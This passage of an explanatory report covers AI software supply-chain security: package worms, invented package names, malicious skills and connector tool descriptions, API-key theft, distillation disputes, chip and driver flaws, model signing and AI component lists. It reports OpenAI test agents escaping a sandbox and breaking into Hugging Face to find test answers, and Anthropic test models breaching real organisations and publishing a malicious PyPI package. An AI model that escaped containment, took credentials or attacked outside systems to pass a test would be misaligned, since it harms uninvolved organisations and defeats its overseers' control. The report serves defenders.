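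Software from the security company Socket flagged each malicious version in under six minutes, according to IT-Administrator's *Hunderte npm- und PyPI-Pakete mit Malware infiziert*. But OpenNET's *В 42 NPM-пакета TanStack интегрирован самораспространяющийся червь* reports that it took an hour and a half to block them. The most popular package has 12 million downloads a week, or about 107,000 in 90 minutes, though many of those would have been of older, clean versions.

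The worm reached the French AI developer Mistral less than three and a half hours after the TanStack releases. Mistral (2026) traced the problem to one developer's device and found no effect on its wider infrastructure. The worm infected kits that customers use to connect their programs to Mistral's models. The npm versions could do nothing because they called a missing file, but on Linux computers the Python version stole credentials as soon as a program imported it.

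According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attack infected two employee devices, and the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories those employees could use. OpenAI found no evidence that they had reached customer data or altered its software. But the repositories contained the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so someone who stole them might have been able to make a fake ChatGPT app look genuine. OpenAI replaced the certificates, had Apple and other platform providers watch for misuse, and gave Mac users until 12 June to update their apps. It had already begun setting its computers to wait before installing new package releases, but the two infected devices did not have that setting yet.

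Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, detected the attack on the day it happened and replaced many of its tokens, but missed one. The attackers used it to enter the company's code repositories and then demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that its later investigation found no access to customers' production systems.

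The worm left a program on developers' machines that checked the stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds and could delete the user's files if the token stopped working. Victims therefore had reason to remove the program before revoking the token, even though the thieves could keep using the token until then.

Published counts of the damage disagree:

| Source | Packages | Malicious versions |
|---|---|---|
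| TanStack, its own packages only | 42 | 84 |
| NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* | At least 169 | 373 |
| SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) | Over 170 on npm, 2 on PyPI | 404 |
| OpenNET | More than 400 on npm | Not given for the whole attack |

NewMaxx and SafeDep report similar numbers of packages, and the small difference is probably because they stopped counting at different times. OpenNET's figure is so close to SafeDep's 404 versions that OpenNET may have mistaken versions for packages. None of these totals measures harm. They presumably count each of Mistral's nine npm versions, which could not run their malicious code, the same as a version of a popular package that might have reached thousands of machines.

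Akamai reported that the worm's source code appeared on GitHub the next day, so other groups could adapt it. In another npm attack, Endor Labs (2026) had verified 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages by 4 August and expected to find more.

### Tensorlake, October 2026

Tensorlake sells sandboxes, which are isolated environments where companies can run AI agents and the code those agents write. Attackers compromised its npm package on 8 October 2026. Developers install this package on their own machines, outside the sandbox, and the malicious code ran during installation. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that researchers detected the release about 11 minutes after publication. The package averages about 12,000 downloads a week, or roughly 13 every 11 minutes.

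That is fast, but the attackers had added their first malicious file to the project's code under a maintainer's name on 7 October, about a day before the release, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026). Anyone watching changes to the public code could have caught the attack before any customer installed the compromised release.

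### Packages that models invent

Attackers who can get people to install a malicious package do not need to steal a credential. Coding models make this easier because they sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. A model generates a plausible package name as it does any other text, without necessarily checking the registry. If it tends to invent the same name for many users, an attacker can register that name and wait for users to install the package.

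*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) measured how often models recommend packages that do not exist, using 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code written by 16 models. About 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended were invented, compared with 21.7% for open models. When the researchers repeated a set of prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of the names came back in all ten repeats. These models are now old, and the rates for current ones may be quite different.

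Even a low rate of invented package names could be enough for an attacker. If models recommended a million packages a day and invented 0.1% of them, they would recommend 1,000 nonexistent packages daily. An agent that tries to install one normally gets an error and can correct itself. But if an attacker has registered the name, the attacker's package installs without an error.

An AI agent can also publish a malicious package. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI that ran on 15 real systems. To the owners of those systems, this would have looked much like a criminal attack. Testers can prevent such accidents by giving an agent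 a private copy of the registry with no route to the real one, though this makes the test less realistic.

### Connectors, skills and settings files

Agents have dependencies that ordinary programs lack. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. The retailer might install an MCP connector for its help desk. The connector is a program with its own dependencies, and it often holds a password for the service it connects to. It also gives the model a written description of each tool, where an attacker can hide more instructions. Even a legitimate connector can install a malicious package, as happened when an MCP plug-in brought LiteLLM onto FutureSearch's computer.

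A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a user downloads to teach an agent a task. Malicious instructions in a skill can work better than those in a stranger's email, because the user has told the agent to follow the skill. In early 2026, Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a registry for the OpenClaw agent, and judged 341 (about 12%) malicious. Nearly all of these seemed to come from one campaign. The finding shows how easily one group could put hundreds of malicious skills in a new registry, but 12% is not a good estimate of the share in other registries.

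Coding assistants also read settings files from the project folder, and some of these files can start commands. The Tensorlake malware wrote such files for Claude Code and VS Code, a popular code editor, so that it would run again when someone opened the project. Removing the infected package would not remove these files, and a colleague who copied the project could receive them without installing the package.

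Attackers have also compromised a coding assistant, the open-source Cline. Cline used an automated process to sort incoming reports, and an attacker who could run code in that process could interfere with Cline's releases. The researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until he published it on 9 February (Cline, 2026). It then removed the vulnerable process within 30 minutes but failed to replace its npm token properly.

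On 17 February someone used a compromised token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. The people affected had not agreed to install a second agent, and the same release could have installed anything. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) is therefore too generous when it says that the release delivered no malicious code because OpenClaw is a legitimate project.

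### Defences and their costs

None of the common precautions would have stopped all of these attacks.

| Precaution | Where it helps | Where it falls short | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions: install only an exact, approved release | Protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image | Someone may approve a bad release | Staff must review updates, and security fixes arrive later |
| Delay before adopting new releases | Would have kept the infected package off OpenAI's two devices | Malware may stay hidden for longer than the delay | Urgent fixes also wait |
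| Blocking installation scripts | Would have stopped Tensorlake's malware from starting | Mistral's Python package ran on import | Some legitimate packages stop working |
| Short-lived credentials | A stolen credential soon becomes useless | TanStack's attackers used one before it expired | Publishers must change how they release software |
| Isolated builds | Would have kept LiteLLM's publishing credentials away from the scanner | Does not protect developers' laptops | Builds are slower and harder to maintain |
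| Least privilege: give each program only the access it needs | Limits what any malicious package can steal | Some people and programs need powerful access | Extra approvals interrupt work |

Waiting even one day to install new releases seems worthwhile, since people identified the malicious releases of LiteLLM, TanStack and Tensorlake within hours. But a delay works only if somebody else examines the package in the meantime. Automated scanners did that for TanStack. A user discovered the malicious LiteLLM release after their computer crashed, so it might have been found later if every user had waited. Companies also need a way to install urgent security fixes early, but they should check these exceptions carefully because an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

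Pinning has to cover the whole dependency tree, including the tools that build and scan the software. Pinning is more secure if the installer also checks each file's hash. Someone also has to maintain the list of pinned versions, because a company that never updates them will accumulate known flaws.

Short-lived credentials help only if the project also removes its long-lived ones. Mistral's Python project normally published through a system that issues temporary credentials, but the attackers' upload bypassed it, according to GitLab's advisory database entry *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026). The project presumably still accepted uploads by another route. Dholakia and Jaff plan to use temporary credentials for LiteLLM and to run its tests, security scans and releases in separate environments. These measures work well together because the separation keeps a compromised scanner from reaching the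 temporary credentials.

For the retailer, least privilege would mean installing new packages on a machine that holds no customer records or publishing tokens. The help-desk connector would get an account that can read support messages but cannot issue refunds, so the assistant would need a separate, more closely controlled tool for those. Engineers would find this slower than using one account for everything.

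The retailer can also use fewer packages. LiteLLM escaped the May attack because it sends requests directly to Mistral's servers instead of installing Mistral's package (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026). A small company could do the same for a simple connection, but it would have to write and maintain the code itself, including any security fixes the package's developers would otherwise have supplied.

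## Weaknesses in hosted services, hardware and shared platforms

A company that uses a model hosted on the developer's servers has fewer software packages to maintain, but it depends on machines it cannot inspect. If the furniture retailer used a hosted model for its assistant instead of downloading one, every customer's message would pass through another company's computers.

### What a customer trusts when it rents a model

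A provider usually serves many customers from the same machines and relies on software to keep their data separate. If that separation fails, one customer's conversations could appear in another's answers. The provider may also rent its servers from a cloud company and pay another firm to store its logs, and its customers may never learn who these companies are.

Those logs contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, so a thief would want them, but they may also be the only record of an attack. If the provider deletes them after a week, an investigator who arrives in the second week has little evidence to examine.

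The provider can also change the model or its filters while the retailer's software stays the same. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it added safeguards against copying. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that some developers had to update their software and that the new classifiers could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. At that rate, a retailer sending 50,000 requests a month would have fewer than 50 blocked. This is tolerable for delivery questions, but less so if the assistant stops halfway through a refund.

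A chain of contracts can leave no one responsible for a security failure. Suppose a retailer hires a help-desk company that rents its AI model from a developer, the developer rents servers from a cloud provider, and the provider's log-storage contractor leaks the addresses of the retailer's customers. The retailer has a contract only with the help-desk company, which may have limited its liability to a year's fees. Every supplier may have met its obligations, because no contract required anyone to protect that log.

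The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise buyers to identify subcontractors and negotiate audit rights, service continuity plans and limits on the use of the buyer's data for training. A bank can probably get such terms, but a small retailer will usually have to accept the provider's standard contract or go elsewhere.

### Stolen keys and resold access

A program identifies itself to a hosted model with an API key, a long secret string, and the provider bills the key's owner for each token of text. Anyone who steals the key can use the model at the owner's expense. Unit 42 calls this "token jacking" because API keys are also called tokens.

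Most stolen access goes to people who want to pay less for a model, or to use one that the developer doesn't sell in their country. They buy credit from a "transfer station", a reseller that forwards their requests using a changing pool of keys. Many of these resellers advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. Thieves find keys in exposed files and code, or collect them with worms like those that spread through npm. A stolen developer account is worth more than a single key, since it may let the thief create new keys, remove spending limits and turn off alerts.

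Unit 42 has handled cases in which a transfer station began using an exposed key within minutes, and the charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped them. Business Standard reported losses of "millions of dollars", but Unit 42's account does not support that figure. Victims are unlikely to recover the money from the provider.

Okta, a company that manages logins, found that some discounted access comes instead from sellers exploiting free sign-up bonuses and start-up credits, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*. The developer bears the cost in those cases.

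Buyers also take a risk, because the reseller can read everything they send and may pass their requests to an inferior model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines resellers that make false claims about which model they supply, and attributes the market partly to researchers who cannot afford official access or live where developers do not offer it.

A spending limit is the simplest protection. If the retailer normally spends $200 a day and sets a hard daily limit of $1,000, a thief can cost it at most $1,000 a day until someone notices. Without a limit, the first warning may be the monthly bill. But a hard limit would also switch off the assistant on an unusually busy day, so the retailer might prefer an alert at $400 and a higher cutoff. Unit 42 also recommends short-lived keys and keys that work only from the company's own network.

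### Copying a model through its answers

Transfer stations have also become part of a dispute between American and Chinese AI developers over distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic and most other leading providers forbid customers from doing it with the providers' models.

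For a question *x*, the teacher produces an answer *y* with probability *p*ₜ(*y* | *x*). The student cannot see these probabilities, only the answers, so its developer adjusts it to make −log *p*ₛ(*y* | *x*) small on average. That average equals

*H*(*p*ₜ) + KL(*p*ₜ ‖ *p*ₛ)

*H* measures how varied the teacher's answers are, which the student cannot affect. KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero only when they match. Suppose the teacher recommends a refund 80% of the time and a replacement 20% of the time. A student that recommends each half the time has an average loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. Its loss falls to the minimum, 0.50, when it matches the teacher's proportions.

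In distillation, the student model learns to imitate the teacher model on the kinds of questions the student's developer asked. It does not recover the teacher's weights, although *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) treats distillation attacks and "model extraction" as the same thing. The student's developer still needs a decent model to start from and enough chips to train it.

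In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were distilling its models. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic gave much larger figures in September, which EconoTimes summarises. The figures cover different periods, so the comparison below uses daily averages.

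| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

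On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA made a similar accusation against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies alleged that the companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government likely knew. The agencies accepted that distillation itself is legitimate but objected to the companies misusing accounts and trying to get around providers' controls.

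China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the claims were groundless and had no legal basis. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique which American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The article adds that the advisory offered no evidence. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment in June, when Anthropic first accused it. DeepSeek had not publicly addressed OpenAI's allegations as of February, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026).

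Some of the criticism came from the United States. Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, accused Anthropic itself of stealing training data, and others asked why a company that trained on the open internet should object when somebody learns from its answers (Financial Express' *‘Anthropic has to pay Billions for Theft’*). The complaint about consistency is reasonable, but it doesn't affect whether the accounts were fraudulent.

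Anthropic's evidence is fairly specific. It says that accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests, that some request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of a new Claude release. It also says that other companies saw some of the same actors. But its post does not include the underlying records, and Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with the companies it accuses and uses the allegations to argue for chip export controls. The ministry's general defence of distillation does not answer the specific claims about accounts. Large-scale copying seems likely from what both sides have published. How much it improved the Chinese models is much less clear, because a count of exchanges does not measure what a model learned from them.

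A large number of requests does not prove copying. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages about 670 per account, which an ordinary business could exceed in a day. A company that uses Claude to grade its support conversations would send the same prompt thousands of times with small changes, much as a distiller would. Anthropic therefore looks for many linked accounts whose requests all target the same narrow skill. Resellers make this harder by mixing distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so an account's link to a reseller does not show what its user was doing. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

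Stricter checks inconvenience honest customers. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. Anthropic's own early estimate is that its newer safeguards reduced the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, but distillers have a strong incentive to look for ways around them.

### Drivers, firmware and shared chips

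A hosted model relies on software that most customers never see. Firmware on the accelerator chip controls it, and a driver lets the operating system use it. Container tools make the chip available inside containers, the separate packages in which customers' programs run. Drivers and container tools often have extensive control over the whole machine, so a flaw in one can break the separation between customers.

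The chip's memory needs protection too, because it holds users' model weights and conversations. If the system does not clear that memory before another program uses it, that program may be able to read what remains. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits showed that, on some graphics chips from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination, one program could reconstruct a language model's replies to another program.

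In July 2025 another security company, Wiz, described a serious flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which cloud providers use to give containers access to NVIDIA chips. One set-up step ran with full powers over the machine but accepted settings from the customer's container. A malicious customer could use those settings to take control of the machine, including other customers' data and models on it. NVIDIA fixed the flaw, numbered CVE-2025-23266, in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. Each cloud provider then had to install the new version, and a company that only rented a model had no direct way to check whether its provider had done so.

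The Australian agency and its partners recommend signed drivers and firmware, verified start-up and a separate network for managing the machines. These measures keep out tampered software, but the vulnerable toolkit was genuine NVIDIA software. Giving each customer a whole machine would have contained the damage better, but it leaves expensive chips idle when that customer isn't using them.

### The dispute over NVIDIA's chips in China

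The toolkit flaw was a mistake that researchers could reproduce, but China's government has raised the possibility of a deliberate backdoor in a chip, meaning a hidden way to track or control the hardware. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for China under US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips and said that American experts had described NVIDIA's location and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

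NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware. It argued that building them in would endanger everyone, because hackers could find and use them too.

The regulator published no technical finding with its summons. The lawmakers' proposal gives Chinese buyers a reason to worry about future chips, but it is not evidence that the H20 contained anything hidden. NVIDIA's denial is also hard to verify, because customers cannot inspect a chip's full design or all of its firmware. A convincing accusation would need a test that other laboratories could repeat, such as a command that makes an unmodified H20 report its position or shut down.

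### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's test agents broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, the model hub from which the retailer and many other companies download files. The agents had escaped an isolated test environment through flaws in its software, and they were looking for answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

OpenAI's technical report, published in August, says the agents ran commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face. They copied four private code repositories and took credentials that gave them administrator access to a cluster of servers. They also altered one private source repository, but the change never entered a release. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, and checked its published packages and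 found them clean. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a later statement that the only customer content the agents read was five datasets that seemed to contain test problems and solutions.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using language models to sort its security alerts, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July and said that its own security team had discovered the activity. The timeline in the August report is less favourable to OpenAI. Its monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to the tests but let them continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal package service, yet cyber tests resumed two days later. The alert that led OpenAI to discover its involvement came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure.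 Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and was told they had already been cancelled.

Hugging Face and OpenAI needed each other's information to reconstruct the whole incident. Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 actions on its servers but did not know who the attacker was. OpenAI had the agents but did not know where they had been, until the two companies' records were linked by matching credentials.

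The investigation also showed a problem with relying on hosted models. Hugging Face first asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked requests full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from Z.AI, one of the companies the US agencies accused two months later. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test such a model before they need it, though a small company may struggle to pay for the machines to run one.

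The agents were looking for test answers. A criminal with the same access might have tried to replace the files of popular models, add malicious code to the packages used to download them, or publish under the names of trusted developers. Requesting one exact version would protect the retailer from a later substitution, but it would not protect a new customer who copied the version's identifier from a page the attacker had already changed.

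The agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, because the application required no login. Modal says its isolation held, so the agents did not reach other customers. The customer was responsible for requiring a login, and Modal for isolating customers from one another. This division worked here because Modal's isolation did not depend on the customer securing its own application.

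### When an outside firm runs the tests

A developer that hires an evaluation firm adds another supplier, which handles models with some safeguards switched off. The firm's network settings determine whether an agent attacks imitation companies or real ones. SC Media reports that in one of Anthropic's misconfigured tests, the agent that published the malicious Python package then entered a security vendor's systems using credentials from a machine that had installed the package.

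When an outside firm runs such a test, it controls the network, but the developer knows more about what the model can do. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can also watch its requests. Each may therefore expect the other to notice an escape, and the victims have no contract with either. The two could agree beforehand who watches the test, who can stop it at night and who calls any outsider whose systems the agent has entered.

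A simple precaution is to have an ordinary program try to reach the internet from the test machine and cancel the run if it succeeds. This would catch a connection left open by mistake, but it would not have caught OpenAI's agents, which started without direct internet access and found their own way online.

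## Signatures and component lists for AI systems

The furniture retailer can ask for records of which file it received, who published the file and what went into it, but it cannot watch a developer train the model or a volunteer package it. People often think these records prove more than they do.

### Hashes, signatures and attestations

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a number of 256 binary digits. Changing one letter in the file changes about half of those digits. To find a different file with the same hash, an attacker would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ files (roughly 10⁷⁷), which no computer can do. So if the retailer's download has the expected hash, it is for practical purposes identical to the file that was originally hashed. The match does not show who hashed that file. If the hash came from the same web page as the file, an intruder could have replaced both.

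A digital signature ties the hash to whoever holds a secret. The publisher keeps a private key and hands out a matching public key. Its software computes

*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(file))

and anyone can then run Verify(public key, *H*(file), *s*), which succeeds only if somebody with the private key signed that exact hash. That person may still have been dishonest, or may have stolen the key. The retailer also has to know whose public key it is using, since the people behind the false Privacy Filter could have signed their files with a key of their own. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* keeps the two checks apart. NVIDIA's software compares hashes automatically after a download, but customers verify the signature themselves.

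A provenance attestation uses the same kind of signature to link a file's hash to a claim about its source and build process. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, also covers signed claims about a model's properties, such as a test score. Each claim includes the words "as attested by identity A". Verification proves that A made the claim about this exact file, but whether the claim is true depends on A's honesty and on how much of the process A could observe. CoSAI advises deciding beforehand which identities to trust, and trusting an identity less once it has made a false claim.

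### How model signing works

If a developer signed only a model's weights, an attacker could change the settings or a separate chat template without invalidating the signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) therefore designed a format that covers all the files together (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signing program hashes every file, writes the hashes into a list called a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so the publisher does not have to alter the model.

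To verify the model, the retailer's software checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hash of each file on disk and compares it with the hash in the manifest. If any hash differs, the check fails. Separate hashes also save time, because a computer can calculate several at once. A processor core that hashes 1 gigabyte a second would need over two minutes for the 131-gigabyte Llama 3.1 model in NVIDIA's catalogue, but 16 such cores could finish in about eight seconds if the disk supplied the data fast enough.

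If a publisher signs models with a long-lived key, anyone who steals the key can sign malicious models until somebody notices. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, explains the project's alternative. The training program first proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority, for example as a particular company's automated job. The authority issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The program signs the model, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log. The publisher distributes proof of the log entry with the model, so the retailer can verify the signature long after the certificate has expired. The retailer has to specify the identity it expects, because a stranger can also produce a valid signature.

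The log lets a company discover that a rogue employee has released a model under its name, provided somebody monitors the log. It does not prevent the release, although Sigstore's announcement suggests that it does.

Version 1.0 of the signing software came out in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). NVIDIA says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, and claims that this made it the first major model hub to offer signatures. HiddenLayer, whose staff help lead the project, says that Google's Kaggle hub is adopting the format too. Nobody seems to have published how many of the millions of models on Hugging Face are signed.

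CoSAI goes too far in saying that signatures completely eliminate the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model. An attacker who controls a hub could remove the signature, and a customer who accepts unsigned models would notice nothing. NVIDIA also instructs customers to download its public certificate from the same catalogue service as the model. An intruder with full control of that service might replace the model, signature and certificate together. The retailer can reduce this risk by saving the certificate once, comparing it with a copy from elsewhere, and refusing any model that fails signature verification.

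The developer's signature does not cover the quantised copy that the retailer downloaded. The volunteer would have to sign that copy and add an attestation that identifies the original model and the conversion program. If the program gives the same output every time, an engineer can check the attestation by repeating the conversion on the signed original and comparing hashes.

### Valid attestations on malicious packages

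*Mini Shai-Hulud: What SLSA Can and Cannot Do* (2026), written by the SLSA project, examines why valid attestations did not protect customers when attackers published infected TanStack packages through TanStack's own release process in May 2026. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that grades how well a build process protects its output and records. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release process and the service that ran the build, so a customer who checked all of these details would still have installed a program that stole passwords.

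According to the SLSA project, npm's built-in attestations reach SLSA's Build Level 2, not Level 3 as several reports on the packages said. At Level 2, a hosted service builds the software and signs the record of the build. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build cannot plant files in a cache that another uses, reach the service's signing secrets, or influence a later build's environment. TanStack's attackers did all three, so a service that met Level 3 would have blocked their route.

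The SLSA project has some incentive to blame the build service instead of its own standard, but it also says that Level 3's isolated builds would still package whatever is in the source code, including a malicious file like the one in Tensorlake's.

Level 2 attestations can still stop simpler attacks. If LiteLLM had published attestations and its customers had required them, the versions that attackers uploaded directly to PyPI would probably have failed the check. The malicious TanStack releases would have passed even a strict attestation check, but both automated runs that published them ended in failure. Ordinary verification tools do not check whether the publishing run failed. The SLSA project says that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

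An attestation shows where a product came from, but checking whether it is safe requires examining the product itself. For ordinary software, an independent group can rebuild a package from the same source on its own machines and compare the results. At TanStack, this comparison would have revealed a difference caused by the poisoned cache. Doing the same for a large language model would be expensive because it requires repeating the training, and even then small differences in calculation can produce different weights.

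Proof of origin is therefore weaker evidence of safety for models than for other software. A developer that unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned documents could sign the resulting model, and the signature would still pass every check. CoSAI acknowledges that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It proposes that developers add signed test results, which would stop others from altering the scores. But signing the results would not help reveal a backdoor if the tests never included its trigger.

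### The G7's component list for AI

Signatures identify files, but a company also needs to know which files and data its systems contain. On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, its first guidance on what a list of an AI system's components should include. The cybersecurity agencies of Germany, Italy, France, Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan wrote it with the European Commission. Italy and Germany led the work, which ran from August 2025 to February 2026. The guidance groups 50 fields into seven clusters.

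| Cluster | Fields | Principal contents |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when and with which tool; the author's signature; how components depend on one another |
| System level properties | 9 | Components, producer and version; how data flows and how the system uses it; intended application |
| Models | 13 | Name, version, producer and hash; the model it came from; training methods; known limitations; licence |
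| Datasets properties | 10 | Content, origin, hash, sensitivity and licence; how people collected and labelled the data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system; a link to a hardware list |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, security contacts and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results; operating measures such as uptime |

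The guidance is voluntary, and the group states that it creates no requirements, standards or legislation. The group considered a field for how much a system may decide on its own, but left it out because countries may handle autonomy differently, for instance through safety rules. This omission is unfortunate for agents. Someone assessing the retailer's assistant would want to know whether it can issue refunds without a clerk, but would have to infer this from the description of its data flows.

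These fields add to the ones that apply to all software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published with 17 other organisations on 29 July 2026, replaced a US government list from 2021 and has 17 data fields, ten of them new. Nine of the 17 fields describe the SBOM itself and largely match the G7's metadata cluster. The other eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, dependencies, hash and hash algorithm.

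The 2021 version covered only the packages that a program uses directly, while the new one also covers those packages' own dependencies. CISA and its partners added no fields for AI and instead refer readers to the G7 guidance. The retailer would therefore describe every software package with the general fields, then use the G7's additional fields for its model, its data and the system as a whole.

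Some of the G7's fields are defined too loosely. The model hash can cover the weights, the model file or other related files, so a supplier could leave the chat template out of the hash. A hash of the signed manifest would be better, because the manifest covers every file. Similarly, the dataset hash for a dataset like LAION-400M might cover only the list of web addresses and not the images. Several other fields accept a link to a document, but a program cannot easily compare documents, and the owner can edit the document later.

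### A list for the retailer's assistant

Suppose the retailer makes a short component list for its assistant. The names and hashes below are invented, and a full list would also include the author, date, tool and signature.

| Item | Version | Producer | Hash begins | Relationships and other details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak-9B-Support (model) | 1.3 | Retailer | 7c1e | Fine-tuned from Oak-9B 2.0, whose hash begins 4be0; Oak-9B's training data unknown |
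| Support-Chats (dataset) | March 2026 | Retailer | d95a | Used to fine-tune Oak-9B-Support; contains customers' personal data |
| ServeLib (library) | 0.8.2 | Volunteer project | 19f3 | Loads the model; depends on FetchLib |
| FetchLib (library) | 3.1.0 | Unknown | a260 | Installed by ServeLib |

A security company then reports that FetchLib 3.1.0 steals passwords. The retailer's software searches the component lists for all its systems and finds that the assistant uses that version. The engineers never chose FetchLib, but the list shows that ServeLib brought it in, so they know which package to update or replace. They disconnect the server, replace every password and key it could reach, install a safe version and make a new list. They still need the server's logs to find out whether the malicious code ran and what it took.

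If the report had named only version 3.2.0, the engineers could have ruled the assistant out within minutes, provided the list was complete. CISA also recommends matching component lists with security advisories, such as a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) document, a machine-readable notice in which a producer can say whether a known flaw affects its product. With this notice, the retailer could avoid an urgent update when the assistant contains a flawed library but never uses the flawed part.

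Suppose someone reports a backdoor in Oak-9B 2.0. The hash of the retailer's model will not match the one in the report, because fine-tuning changed the weights. The engineers can connect their model to the report only because the component list names the original model. They can then stop the assistant from issuing refunds and, if the report includes the trigger, test the assistant with it. They cannot tell from the list whether the backdoor survived the fine-tuning.

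A compromised dataset takes more work. If a contractor added false refund approvals to Support-Chats, the retailer can search for every model it fine-tuned on that dataset. The engineers would then have to fine-tune Oak-9B again on clean conversations. The hash would help them tell whether a backup is the same file or an earlier version to check for cleaner data.

This list covers only what runs as part of the assistant, not the tools on the engineers' laptops, which attacks like those on TanStack and LiteLLM can also infect. The retailer would need a separate inventory of its staff's computers to find those infections.

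### Trade secrets and undocumented data

Suppliers worry that a detailed list would reveal trade secrets and show attackers which flaws to try. CISA and its partners allow suppliers to restrict who sees a list, but ask them to state whether each missing item is unknown or deliberately withheld. A buyer may treat the list as incomplete if the supplier withholds essential information. This seems a fair compromise. A list probably helps attackers only modestly, since they can try known flaws against a system without knowing what it contains.

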